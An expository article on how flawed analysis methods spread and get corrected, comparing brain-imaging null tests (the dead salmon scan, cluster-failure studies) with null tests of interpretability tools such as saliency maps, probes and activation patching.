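# How flawed analysis methods spread and get corrected in interpretability research, with the record of brain imaging as a guide

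## What brain imaging and interpretability measure, and what counts as a flawed method

Interpretability researchers study artificial neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, to work out what information the networks' internal parts carry and how those parts produce an output. Researchers in functional brain imaging similarly try to find out which parts of the human brain take part in activities such as reading or moving a hand. Both groups rely on software to turn their data into a picture or a score because they can't interpret the raw numbers directly. In both fields, some popular software has produced convincing results when there was nothing to find. Researchers exposed a series of these failures in brain imaging from 2009 onward, and others have since measured some of the effects.

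### From scans to a coloured map

The main technique is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Active neurons use more energy, and nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the tissue consumes. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%. Deoxygenated blood weakens the scanner's signal, so the extra oxygenated blood brightens the image, though by less than 1%. The signal peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity.

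In a simple study, a participant lies in the scanner and alternates thirty seconds of finger tapping with thirty seconds of rest while the machine records a series of brain images. Each image consists of voxels, small cubes a few millimetres wide. Researchers preprocess the images before any statistical analysis, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) lists ten common steps. Researchers realign the images to correct for head movement, warp each brain onto a shared template so that the same coordinates mark roughly the same place in every brain, blur the result a little to suppress noise, and filter out slow drifts. The settings vary from study to study. *A Multisensory fMRI Investigation of Nociceptive-Preferential Cortical Regions and Responses*, which compared painful touch with harmless touch, sounds and sights, discarded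 the first three images, kept 451, used 3 mm voxels and blurred them with an 8 mm filter.

Then the software runs one test per voxel. It fits the equation Y = Xβ + ε, where Y is the voxel's signal over time, X contains the factors that might explain that signal, β is the strength of each factor, and ε is noise. One factor is the signal expected if the voxel responded to the task, which is the task's timetable blurred to mimic the slow blood response. Others are nuisance factors such as head motion. If the estimated β for the task differs from zero by more than chance would plausibly produce, the voxel counts as active. A study tests tens of thousands of voxels, and FORRT's *Field-Specific Replication Challenges*, a teaching text on reproducible research, gives 400,000 as a common number. Some voxels will look active by luck alone, so researchers need a multiplicity adjustment, a stricter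 threshold that allows for many tests.

Voxels that pass the threshold get a colour, the rest stay blank, and the software lays the colours over a sharp anatomical scan. This last step adds detail that nobody measured. For *Nonlinear Asymmetric Blood Oxygenation Level Dependent Responses in Somatosensory Cortex*, researchers enlarged maps of 64 × 64 points to 512 × 512 for display, so each measured point became 64 displayed points. The colours represent a test statistic, and a blank area may well contain a real effect that fell below the threshold.

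### What interpretability tools return

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part influences the next. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A language model passes tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers that every layer updates, and the list for one token at one layer is an activation.

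A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an input supposedly mattered to the network's output. For a photograph that the network labels "dog", the map might highlight the ears and snout. Many saliency methods calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They might record activations for a thousand positive and negative film reviews, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. The probe's accuracy on the test reviews measures how well it can distinguish positive from negative.

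Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need such labels. An SAE is a model that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, each with its own strength. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, and they name it by reading the passages where it is strongest.

Unlike these three tools, activation patching changes the network's internal state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard form, in which researchers overwrite some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and see how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". When researchers copy in one activation from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model outputs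 "Paris", which shows that the activation carried enough information to switch the city. Researchers repeat this over many components to assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they claim carries out a particular behaviour.

### Flawed methods, false results, misuse and fraud

A method is flawed if it produces the same kind of result whether or not the thing it is used to find is there. For fMRI that result is a coloured region, for a probe it is high accuracy, and for an SAE it is a list of features that people can name.

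The definition depends on a ratio, the probability of an output when the effect is present divided by its probability when the effect is absent. Suppose an analysis yields a convincing picture 95% of the time when there is an effect and 90% of the time when there is none. The ratio is about 1.06. Someone who gave the effect a 50% probability before seeing the picture should raise that to only about 51%, however detailed the picture is. Studies of real effects cannot reveal this problem because they measure only the first probability. Estimating the second requires a null test, which means running the complete analysis on a system or data set that certainly lacks the effect.

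A sound method can still give a false result. A test with a stated error rate of 5% will find an effect in about one of every twenty data sets that contain none, and the test is not flawed as long as its real error rate matches the stated one. A researcher can also misuse a sound method. Scoring a flexible probe on its own training examples can give high accuracy even on pure noise, but the standard procedure calls for fresh examples, so the fault lies with the researcher. Fraud, in which someone invents or alters the data, has little to do with the method.

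These distinctions matter mainly because different problems need different remedies. Repeating a study is a good way to catch a false result that arose by chance, but it does little against a flawed method. A second team using the same software will probably get the same kind of output from new data, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

Probes are a hard case for the definition because they are a reasonable way to find out whether activations contain some piece of information, but high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses it. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) uses probe accuracy only to measure whether the information is present. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list inferring causation from correlation as the typical pitfall of probing. For an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers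 collected trials on which a language model had picked the wrong answer, and trained a probe on the model's final layer to predict the right one. On one task the probe was right 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, so the activations contained information about the right answer even though the model had answered incorrectly.

In a second experiment, researchers removed the SAE features most closely aligned with a probe that separates true from false statements (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026). Removing features chosen with the help of activation data changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, and removing the probe-aligned features did so only a little over a third as often. A probe may also detect a different property from the one it was built to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that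 may really be picking up how common each word is.

Whether a tool such as a probe is flawed depends on the claim it is used to support. With proper controls, a probe is a sound test of whether information is present in a network. It is a flawed test of whether the network uses that information, because it can score just as well when the network does not. Whether an error counts as misuse or as a flaw in the method depends partly on custom. One researcher who reads too much into a probe's results has misused it, but if a whole field ordinarily reads probes that way, the overreading has become part of the method.

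A flawed pairing can also lead to a true conclusion. Suppose that patching one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) shifts a model's output by 0.5. Researchers who describe circuits tend to reuse such numbers, assuming that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains why patching one head at a time generally cannot test this assumption. Patching the earlier head makes the later one recompute, and patching the later head leaves the earlier one at its normal value, so both experiments can miss an interaction that appears only when the two heads vary independently. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing combinations on one connection of a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, and the later head's effect changed by a median of only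 2.62% of its typical size. They treat the result as exploratory, but the assumption seems to have held for that connection, although patching one head at a time could not have established it.

### Four types of failure

Researchers call an explanation an interpretability illusion when it looks valid but does not reflect the network's computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) separates four types of failure that researchers often call by the same name. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead fish that seemed to show activity.

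Estimation error means that the answer would have been different with another sample, random seed or setting. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines how much circuits vary and warns against trusting the circuit from a single run. Failing to adjust for multiple comparisons also counts as estimation error.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the data badly. Standard fMRI software assumes one typical shape for the blood response. According to Koc and colleagues, the assumed timing can be off by one or two seconds, particularly in patients, and then no value of β will describe the voxel well.

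The third type is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If B is switched off, the output still equals X, so "A alone" is a perfect explanation. If A is switched off instead, "B alone" is just as good, and "both" also fits perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally small.

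A better experiment does help. If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas "B alone" predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves "both". It is obvious which interventions to try in this toy case, but usually not in a large network. A null test may be falsely reassuring, because "A alone" reproduces the behaviour perfectly and so would easily beat anything found in a network with random weights.

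The last type is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity claimed. The probe that detects unused information is one example. Another is the common reading of a stronger fMRI signal as more neural activity and a weaker one as less. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people during tasks such as mental arithmetic. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. Their consumption figures are estimates from MRI, but *Task-evoked deactivations*, which compared fMRI with glucose use, similarly found that glucose use rose in some regions where the fMRI signal stayed flat or fell. A change in blood oxygen can therefore be real and pass every statistical test while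 the conclusion drawn from it about neurons is wrong.

Ordinary statistical precautions address estimation error, and Méloux and colleagues expect null tests to catch much of the mismatch between what a method measures and what researchers claim from it. They regard non-identifiability as the deeper problem because collecting more data of the same kind doesn't resolve it.

### How the two fields differ

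A neural network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, described the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, inspect every weight, and switch neurons off at will. Different laboratories can also study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 447 in layer 4c of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Morcos and Macke also contrasted full access to artificial networks with sparse, noisy recordings from brains.

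fMRI is even less direct, because each voxel combines signals from a great many neurons. Scanning is also expensive, so samples tend to be small. FORRT cites large studies of mental health in which brain measures explained less than 2% of the variation between people. Estimating such a small effect reliably could take thousands of participants.

Researchers can erase what a network has learned and repeat the analysis, but they can't do this with a person's brain. For finding flawed methods, this is probably the most useful difference between the two. A researcher can copy a network, replace some or all of its learned weights with random ones, and run the same analysis on the copy. Méloux and colleagues note that several null tests of this general kind take no more computation than a single run of the network. Twenty random versions are enough for a p-value (the chance of a result at least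 this strong if there were nothing to find) below 0.05, since the smallest value the test can give is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Human brains share an anatomy, so it makes sense to warp different people's scans onto a common template. Artificial networks lack inheritance and a common course of development, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out, so a finding in one network is arguably weaker evidence about other networks than a finding in one brain is about other brains.

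Interpretability also has looser conventions of inference. fMRI researchers can disagree about whether a statistical threshold was strict enough, but they expect a paper to report one. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claims would follow. Five papers offered a good score on a validation measure as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so with caveats. The sample was small and hand-picked, with a single coder. A follow-up on thirty papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked from titles and abstracts, where one would be unlikely to appear.

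Lan and colleagues likewise find no widely enforced standards for checking experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods were too different to compare. Researchers do some of their work on forums and chat servers, where criticism can appear quickly and then get lost, and judgements about which results are valid can soon change. Critics can also work quickly, because they can often download the same network and rerun an analysis without waiting for a scanner. But at this pace, researchers can adopt a new tool before anyone has tested it on a network where it should find nothing.

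## Testing brain-imaging software on data with no effect in it

Researchers can run a null test on brain-imaging software by analysing scans in which the effect is certainly absent. Scans of a dead fish produced false positives when researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. In scans of people who had no task to do, the false positive rate was often far above the stated rate even with the most popular kind of correction.

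### Why tens of thousands of tests produce false positives

A whole-brain scan with 3 mm voxels involves roughly 50,000 tests, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. In early fMRI studies, researchers usually counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. Soares and colleagues point out that this is 50 times stricter than the usual standard in science. But even when there is no real effect, each voxel has a one in a thousand chance of passing, so on average about 50 of the 50,000 will pass.

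The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. Suppose a study runs m independent tests, each with a probability a of a false positive. One test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a, and all m avoid it with probability (1 − a)^m, so

familywise error rate = 1 − (1 − a)^m.

When there is no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% for a single test at α = 0.05 and 51% for fourteen independent tests. At α = 0.001, the chance reaches 50% at about 700 tests. A map built from 50,000 tests is virtually certain to contain at least one false positive.

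The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni method, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each voxel then has to reach 0.05/50,000, or one in a million, and the formula gives a familywise error rate of 4.9%. This is stricter than necessary because the signals of neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, particularly after blurring. The 50,000 voxels therefore amount to far fewer separate tests, and the method misses many real effects. The correlation doesn't change the average of 50 false positives at a threshold of 0.001, but it makes them appear in clumps, which look much more like active brain regions than scattered dots do.

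A more lenient adjustment limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. If 200 voxels pass with that rate limited to 5%, no more than about ten should be false positives.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest. The researchers then processed the scans with SPM, a standard fMRI package, using an ordinary 8 mm blur.

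The researchers looked for voxels with a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest, at p < 0.001 and in groups of at least three. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed, and some of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would be expected by chance, and since false positives clump together, 16 is not surprising. The researchers then repeated the analysis with two corrections for multiple comparisons, one for the false discovery rate and one for the familywise error rate. No voxels passed either correction, even when they raised the permitted rate to 25%.

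The dead salmon study began as a conference poster, and the team was still looking for a journal when Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* covered it. In the full article, Bennett and colleagues reported that 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71%) in five journals in 2008 corrected for multiple comparisons, compared with 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Many of the uncorrected studies relied on a rule of thumb, such as p < 0.005 and at least ten adjoining voxels. Researchers applied the same cut-offs whether they were testing 15,000 voxels or 45,000, so the error rate could not have been the same in both cases.

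Every major software package already offered a proper adjustment, so the salmon scan mainly exposed misuse, although that misuse was common practice. One scan of one fish could not show whether the adjustments kept to their stated error rates. Measuring an error rate takes thousands of analyses, preferably of human scans, because a dead fish has no heartbeat or breathing to disturb the signal and its noise is probably simpler than a living person's.

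### How cluster inference works

Most fMRI researchers who make an adjustment don't judge voxels one at a time. They use cluster inference, which has four steps:

1. The software computes a test statistic for every voxel, as usual.
2. It discards every voxel that falls short of the cluster-defining threshold, commonly p = 0.01 or p = 0.001. In 50,000 voxels of pure noise, about 500 survive at 0.01 and about 50 at 0.001.
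3. It joins surviving voxels that touch into clusters and measures the size of each cluster.
4. It calculates a size that the largest cluster in a brain full of noise would exceed only 5% of the time, and reports every cluster larger than that.

Real activity tends to spread over many adjoining voxels, so a wide patch of weak activity can pass even if no single voxel in it would pass alone. But researchers can only conclude that there is activity somewhere in the cluster, and they depend heavily on the size limit from step 4. To calculate that limit, the software needs a model of how noise behaves. Two of the three main packages, SPM and FSL, use formulas from random field theory, the mathematics of smooth random patterns. The third, AFNI, generates artificial noise and measures the clusters in it.

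### Three million analyses of people at rest

Developers had mostly tested these calculations on simulated data, probably because scans are expensive. By the 2010s, laboratories had put many scans into public archives, including scans of people lying in the machine with no task. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) used such resting scans as null data.

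The researchers invented timetables, for example ten seconds of activity and ten seconds of rest, and had the software look for brain regions that followed them. The participants had never been given a timetable, so any region that seemed to follow one was a false positive. For each setting, the researchers drew 20 or 40 people at random, ran a complete group analysis, and noted whether the software reported any significant cluster. They repeated this 1,000 times with new draws. If the real error rate was 5%, about 50 of the 1,000 analyses should have reported at least one cluster. In other runs they compared two random groups of healthy people, which should not have differed.

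The 2015 preprint reported 1.92 million analyses of scans from 396 people in Beijing and Cambridge, with different timetables, amounts of blurring and group sizes. The journal version, *Cluster failure* (PNAS, 2016), added scans from Oulu in Finland, which brought the totals to 499 people and about 3 million analyses.

Tests of single voxels with a familywise adjustment had error rates at or below 5%, but cluster inference did worse. *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gave typical ranges for the 2016 results. At a cluster-defining threshold of 0.001, most error rates lay between 5% and 15%. At 0.01, most lay between 15% and 40%, and the worst was 70%. The preprint also tested a rule of thumb that required p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster of about ten small voxels. With nearly all the software options, this rule produced at least one false cluster in 50–90% of analyses.

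If a reader initially gives an effect a 50% chance of being real, and the analysis detects real effects 90% of the time, a significant cluster should raise that chance to about 95% when the false positive rate is 5%, but only to 75% when it is 30%.

One option in FSL, called FLAME1, often had an error rate below 5% even for clusters, partly because of the null data. FLAME1 estimates how much the true effect varies between people, and this estimate cannot be negative. In resting scans the true variation is zero, so any error in the estimate is an overestimate, which makes the test more cautious. When the researchers compared groups that had performed the same real task, FLAME1 had about the same error rate as FSL's ordinary method. A method can therefore pass a null test because of something peculiar to the null data and still fail in ordinary use.

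### Two wrong assumptions about noise

The size limit in step 4 depends on how strongly the noise in one voxel is correlated with the noise in another some distance away. The packages assumed that this correlation falls off along a Gaussian curve, exp(−r²/2b²), where r is the distance and b sets the width. Real noise is correlated over much longer distances. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture fits better:

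a · exp(−r²/2b²) + (1 − a) · exp(−r/c).

*Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, a study that used AFNI's revised tool, reports fitted values of a = 0.72, b = 3.39 mm and c = 12.11 mm. With these values, the correlation drops to one half at about 4.4 mm. A Gaussian curve that also reaches one half there falls to 0.03 at 10 mm and to less than one in a million at 20 mm, while the mixture gives 0.13 and 0.05 at those distances.

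A large cluster can only form by chance if distant voxels happen to rise together. Software that assumes this almost never happens sets the size limit too low and reports noise clusters as significant. At a threshold of 0.001, clusters are small and depend mostly on correlation over short distances, so the Gaussian curve produces fewer false positives. At 0.01, clusters are larger and the long tail matters more.

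The formulas also assume that noise is equally smooth all over the brain. But noise is smoother in some areas than in others, and chance clusters tend to be larger where it is smoother, so too many of them exceed a single size limit set for the whole brain. Eklund and colleagues mapped the false clusters and found them most often in the posterior cingulate, towards the back of the brain, and least often in white matter.

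A permutation test needs neither assumption. To compare two groups of ten people, the software shuffles the group labels thousands of times, each time recomputing the whole map and recording the size of its largest cluster. If the groups don't really differ, the true labelling is equivalent to a random shuffle, so the right limit is the cluster size that only 5% of shuffles exceed. Each shuffled map comes from real scans and has the same long-range correlations and uneven smoothness as the original. In the null analyses, the permutation test had a false-positive rate close to 5% for comparisons between groups.

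Permutation was less reliable for testing whether one group responds at all than for comparing two groups. With one group there are no labels to shuffle, so the software instead flips the sign of randomly chosen people's results. This works if noise is as likely to push a result up as down, but that wasn't true of some of the resting scans. Permutation's error rate reached 40% in the worst case.

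### Replies from the developers

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, defended the theory behind SPM. They argued that cluster inference fails "when, and only when" the cluster-defining threshold is low, and that this was already well known. Friston and others had described in 1994 how the formula for cluster size is an approximation that holds only at high thresholds. Flandin and Friston repeated the two-group comparison at a threshold of p = 0.001, using voxels close to their original size of 3 mm, and obtained acceptable error rates. The *Cluster failure* team had resampled the scans to 2 mm. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary with the same title, also noted that results from random field theory depend heavily on voxel size.

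Their reply is right that most of the problem occurs at low thresholds, but many researchers were using low thresholds anyway. FSL's default was 0.01, looser than SPM's 0.001. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), which Nichols posted on the blog of his research group, NISOx, breaks down 480 published studies by software and threshold. Of the 68 that used FSL, 53 had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 that used SPM. Nichols also wrote that error rates at 0.001 were almost always above 5%, though sometimes close enough for chance to explain the difference.

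The developers of AFNI objected to a different claim in *Cluster failure*, which had linked a bug to "particularly high" error rates in AFNI. Eklund and colleagues had found the bug while testing the packages. It was in 3dClustSim, the AFNI program that generates artificial noise. The program mishandled the edges of its simulated volume and so set the size limit slightly too low. The bug was 15 years old when the developers fixed it in May 2015. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran the old and repaired versions on the same scans. The bug had added at most about 3–5 percentage points to the error rate at a threshold of 0.01 and 1–2 points at 0.001. AFNI's rates had been similar to those of the other packages, and the 70% figure had not come from AFNI.

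The AFNI team also called the conclusions of *Cluster failure* "unnecessarily alarmist" for quoting the worst result out of thousands instead of a typical one. This criticism seems fair, especially as the paper gave much less prominence to the worst result for permutation, which was 40%. Still, the AFNI team's own longer paper describes the error rates at 0.01 as far too high even after the repair. Replacing the Gaussian curve with the mixture lowered the rates further, but they stayed above 5% for analyses with long blocks of activity. The two teams disagreed mostly about how large the problem was and how to describe it.

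Flandin and Friston had raised a more basic doubt about the null data, because Eklund and colleagues gave every participant the same invented timetable. If something in the scans followed that timetable in many people, such as a drift at the start of scanning, the software would be detecting a real, consistent signal. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tested this by giving each person a different random timetable and by comparing two invented tasks with longer pauses between events. The error rates did not fall, and with the individual timetables they were, if anything, slightly higher.

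The doubt was partly justified. When Eklund and colleagues investigated why permutation tests failed for single groups, they found false activity along the large vein at the top of the brain, in the same place in many participants. The Oulu scans were the worst affected, probably because their voxels were at least twice as large as those from the other sites and picked up more noise from heartbeat and breathing. Comparisons between groups avoided this problem because the vein signal appeared in both groups and cancelled out.

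The researchers then used a program that splits each scan into components and removes those that look like noise. This cleaning, combined with a test for both increases and decreases, brought the permutation method's false positive rate to about 5% for Beijing and Cambridge. For Oulu, they first had to retrain the program on components they had labelled by hand. The same cleaning did not bring the rate for FSL's ordinary cluster inference down to 5%. So the resting scans contained some real signals that were not brain activity, but these signals do not explain the main result.

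### How many studies were affected

The most widely repeated claim in *Cluster failure* was wrong. The paper stated, "These results question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", and many headlines then implied that all of fMRI was suspect, as Discover's *Cluster Failure* recounts. The number was an estimate of the size of the entire fMRI literature, based on a PubMed search that returned 42,158 papers. Nichols wrote that he regretted it, and roughly estimated how many papers the findings did affect.

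He took his proportions from two earlier surveys of published studies, and multiplied them:

| Papers | Share of the row above | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mention fMRI in title or abstract | | 40,000 |
| Contain original data | 80% | 32,000 |
| Make a multiplicity adjustment | 59% | 18,880 |
| Use cluster inference | 79% | 14,915 |
| Use a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or looser | 24% | 3,579 |

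About 15,000 papers had therefore used a method with some inflation, and about 3,500 of them, or 11% of the papers with original data, had used it at the setting where the inflation was severe. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, as NISOx acknowledges, because the surveys covered different journals and years. A later survey of papers from early 2017 found that a similar share of cluster studies, 27%, used a threshold of 0.01 or looser.

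The same figures imply that about 13,000 of the 32,000 papers with data (41%) made no adjustment for multiple tests. Nichols had expected the cluster problem to affect more papers, and hadn't realised how many never adjusted. A few of the 13,000 may have tested only one or two regions and needed no adjustment. Even so, the older problem that the salmon illustrated probably affected more than three times as many papers as the severe form of cluster failure.

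The team repeated the estimate in *Cluster Failure Revisited* (2018), using a narrower search that found about 23,000 papers. They estimated that 2,573 of these used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, but they did not multiply by 80%, the share of papers with original data. Doing so would give about 2,060. Either way, 11% of the papers with original data used such a threshold.

Nichols and his co-authors asked PNAS to replace two sentences to correct the 40,000 figure, but the journal declined, saying the change concerned interpretation, not fact. On 15 July 2016, Discover (2016) reported that Nichols had instead posted the correction on PubMed Commons, a public comment site. PNAS had changed its mind by 19 July and published the correction by mid-August. In the new wording, the findings cast doubt on "a number of fMRI studies" and may have a large effect on how weakly significant results are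 interpreted.

None of these counts is an estimate of how many findings are false. A large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 could well survive a better analysis, but one that only just passed at a threshold of 0.01 is much more doubtful. Eklund and colleagues note that an affected finding may be real and robust, real but too weak to pass a sound test, or false. Rerunning the analysis would at least show which findings stay significant, but nobody can do this for most of these papers because few laboratories archived or shared their data.

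## Testing interpretability tools on networks that have learned nothing

Brain-imaging researchers had to get their null data from scans of a dead fish and resting volunteers, but interpretability researchers can create their own by randomising a network's weights. The randomised network has the same architecture as the original and processes the same inputs, but has learned nothing about dogs, grammar or geography.

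Researchers have run null tests of this kind on saliency maps, probes and SAEs, and many of the tools failed at least one version. Some of the tests were also flawed.

### Saliency maps and an edge detector

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests for image classifiers. For the weight-randomisation test, they took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each stage they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. In other runs they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged.

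The label-randomisation test used small pictures of digits and clothes with shuffled labels, so that a 3 might be labelled 7. A network was trained on these pictures until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess at new pictures. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain how pictures relate to labels.

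The plain gradient, the pixel-by-pixel calculation behind many saliency maps, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which applies a similar calculation to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation failed. It produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, but its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's, also failed.

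For two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values. The outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation, and the maps stayed similar to the originals when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The bird stays visible because multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its outline in place, especially if most of the background is black.

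Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Its output looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation, and it often marked parts of the picture that seemed relevant to the label. They explained the resemblance using a network with a single layer and one small filter, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the units around it are switched on. Across a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of active units stays the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so even a random filter will trace the edges.

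### Objections to the saliency tests

The saliency maps of a trained network and a random one may look alike because both are correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) pointed out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too because there is nothing else to highlight. Many of the photographs used to test Inception also show one centred object.

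They therefore designed tasks where they knew what a correct map should look like. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of categories and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. For an espresso and a baboon, the right answer is "espresso" and a correct map should leave out the baboon. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation also gave different maps for trained and untrained networks when the task was to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

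Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the network, contrary to what the 2018 results had suggested. But on ordinary photographs its maps still looked much the same with or without training, which remains a problem for anyone using the method to debug an ordinary classifier. The evidence from the new tasks also consists of example pictures that readers compare by eye. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map has to depend on the network. They object more broadly that this requirement is too weak to show which method is better, since both methods meet it on the redesigned tasks.

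A program that returned fresh random noise every time would also pass this test, because no two of its maps would match. Randomising from the output down causes another problem. The layers nearest the image keep their trained weights until the last stages, so until then a map that reflects what those layers detect should stay partly the same. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises this version of the test in particular, but researchers have continued to use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a new image classifier from the top down and offered the low correlation between the old and new maps as evidence that the maps reflect the model.

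### Probes and control tasks

A probe can do well on a network that has learned no grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on ELMo's first trained layer. When Hewitt and Liang replaced the trained layers with untrained ones and kept only ELMo's embeddings (the list of numbers that represents each word before the model processes its context), the same kind of probe reached 96.3%.

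The untrained layers scramble the embeddings but leave enough information to identify each word, and the word alone often indicates its part of speech. For example, "the" is a determiner in nearly every sentence. The probe can therefore memorise which words are nouns and which are verbs.

Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so every "dog" might count as an adverb. These tags follow no rule of language, and a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as

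selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point, but it learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to ten units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not help on this task. On a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the control version.

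*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag. Part-of-speech tagging and the control task therefore differ in difficulty as well as in linguistic content, and it is hard to tell which difference the selectivity score reflects.

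*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading selectivity score. A new type of probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. Each random tag in the control task belongs to a particular word, and the activations identify the word. This undermines the usual reasoning that any success must come from the probe because random tags can't be in the activations.

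One alternative is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count is higher when the probe has to memorise a lot. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.

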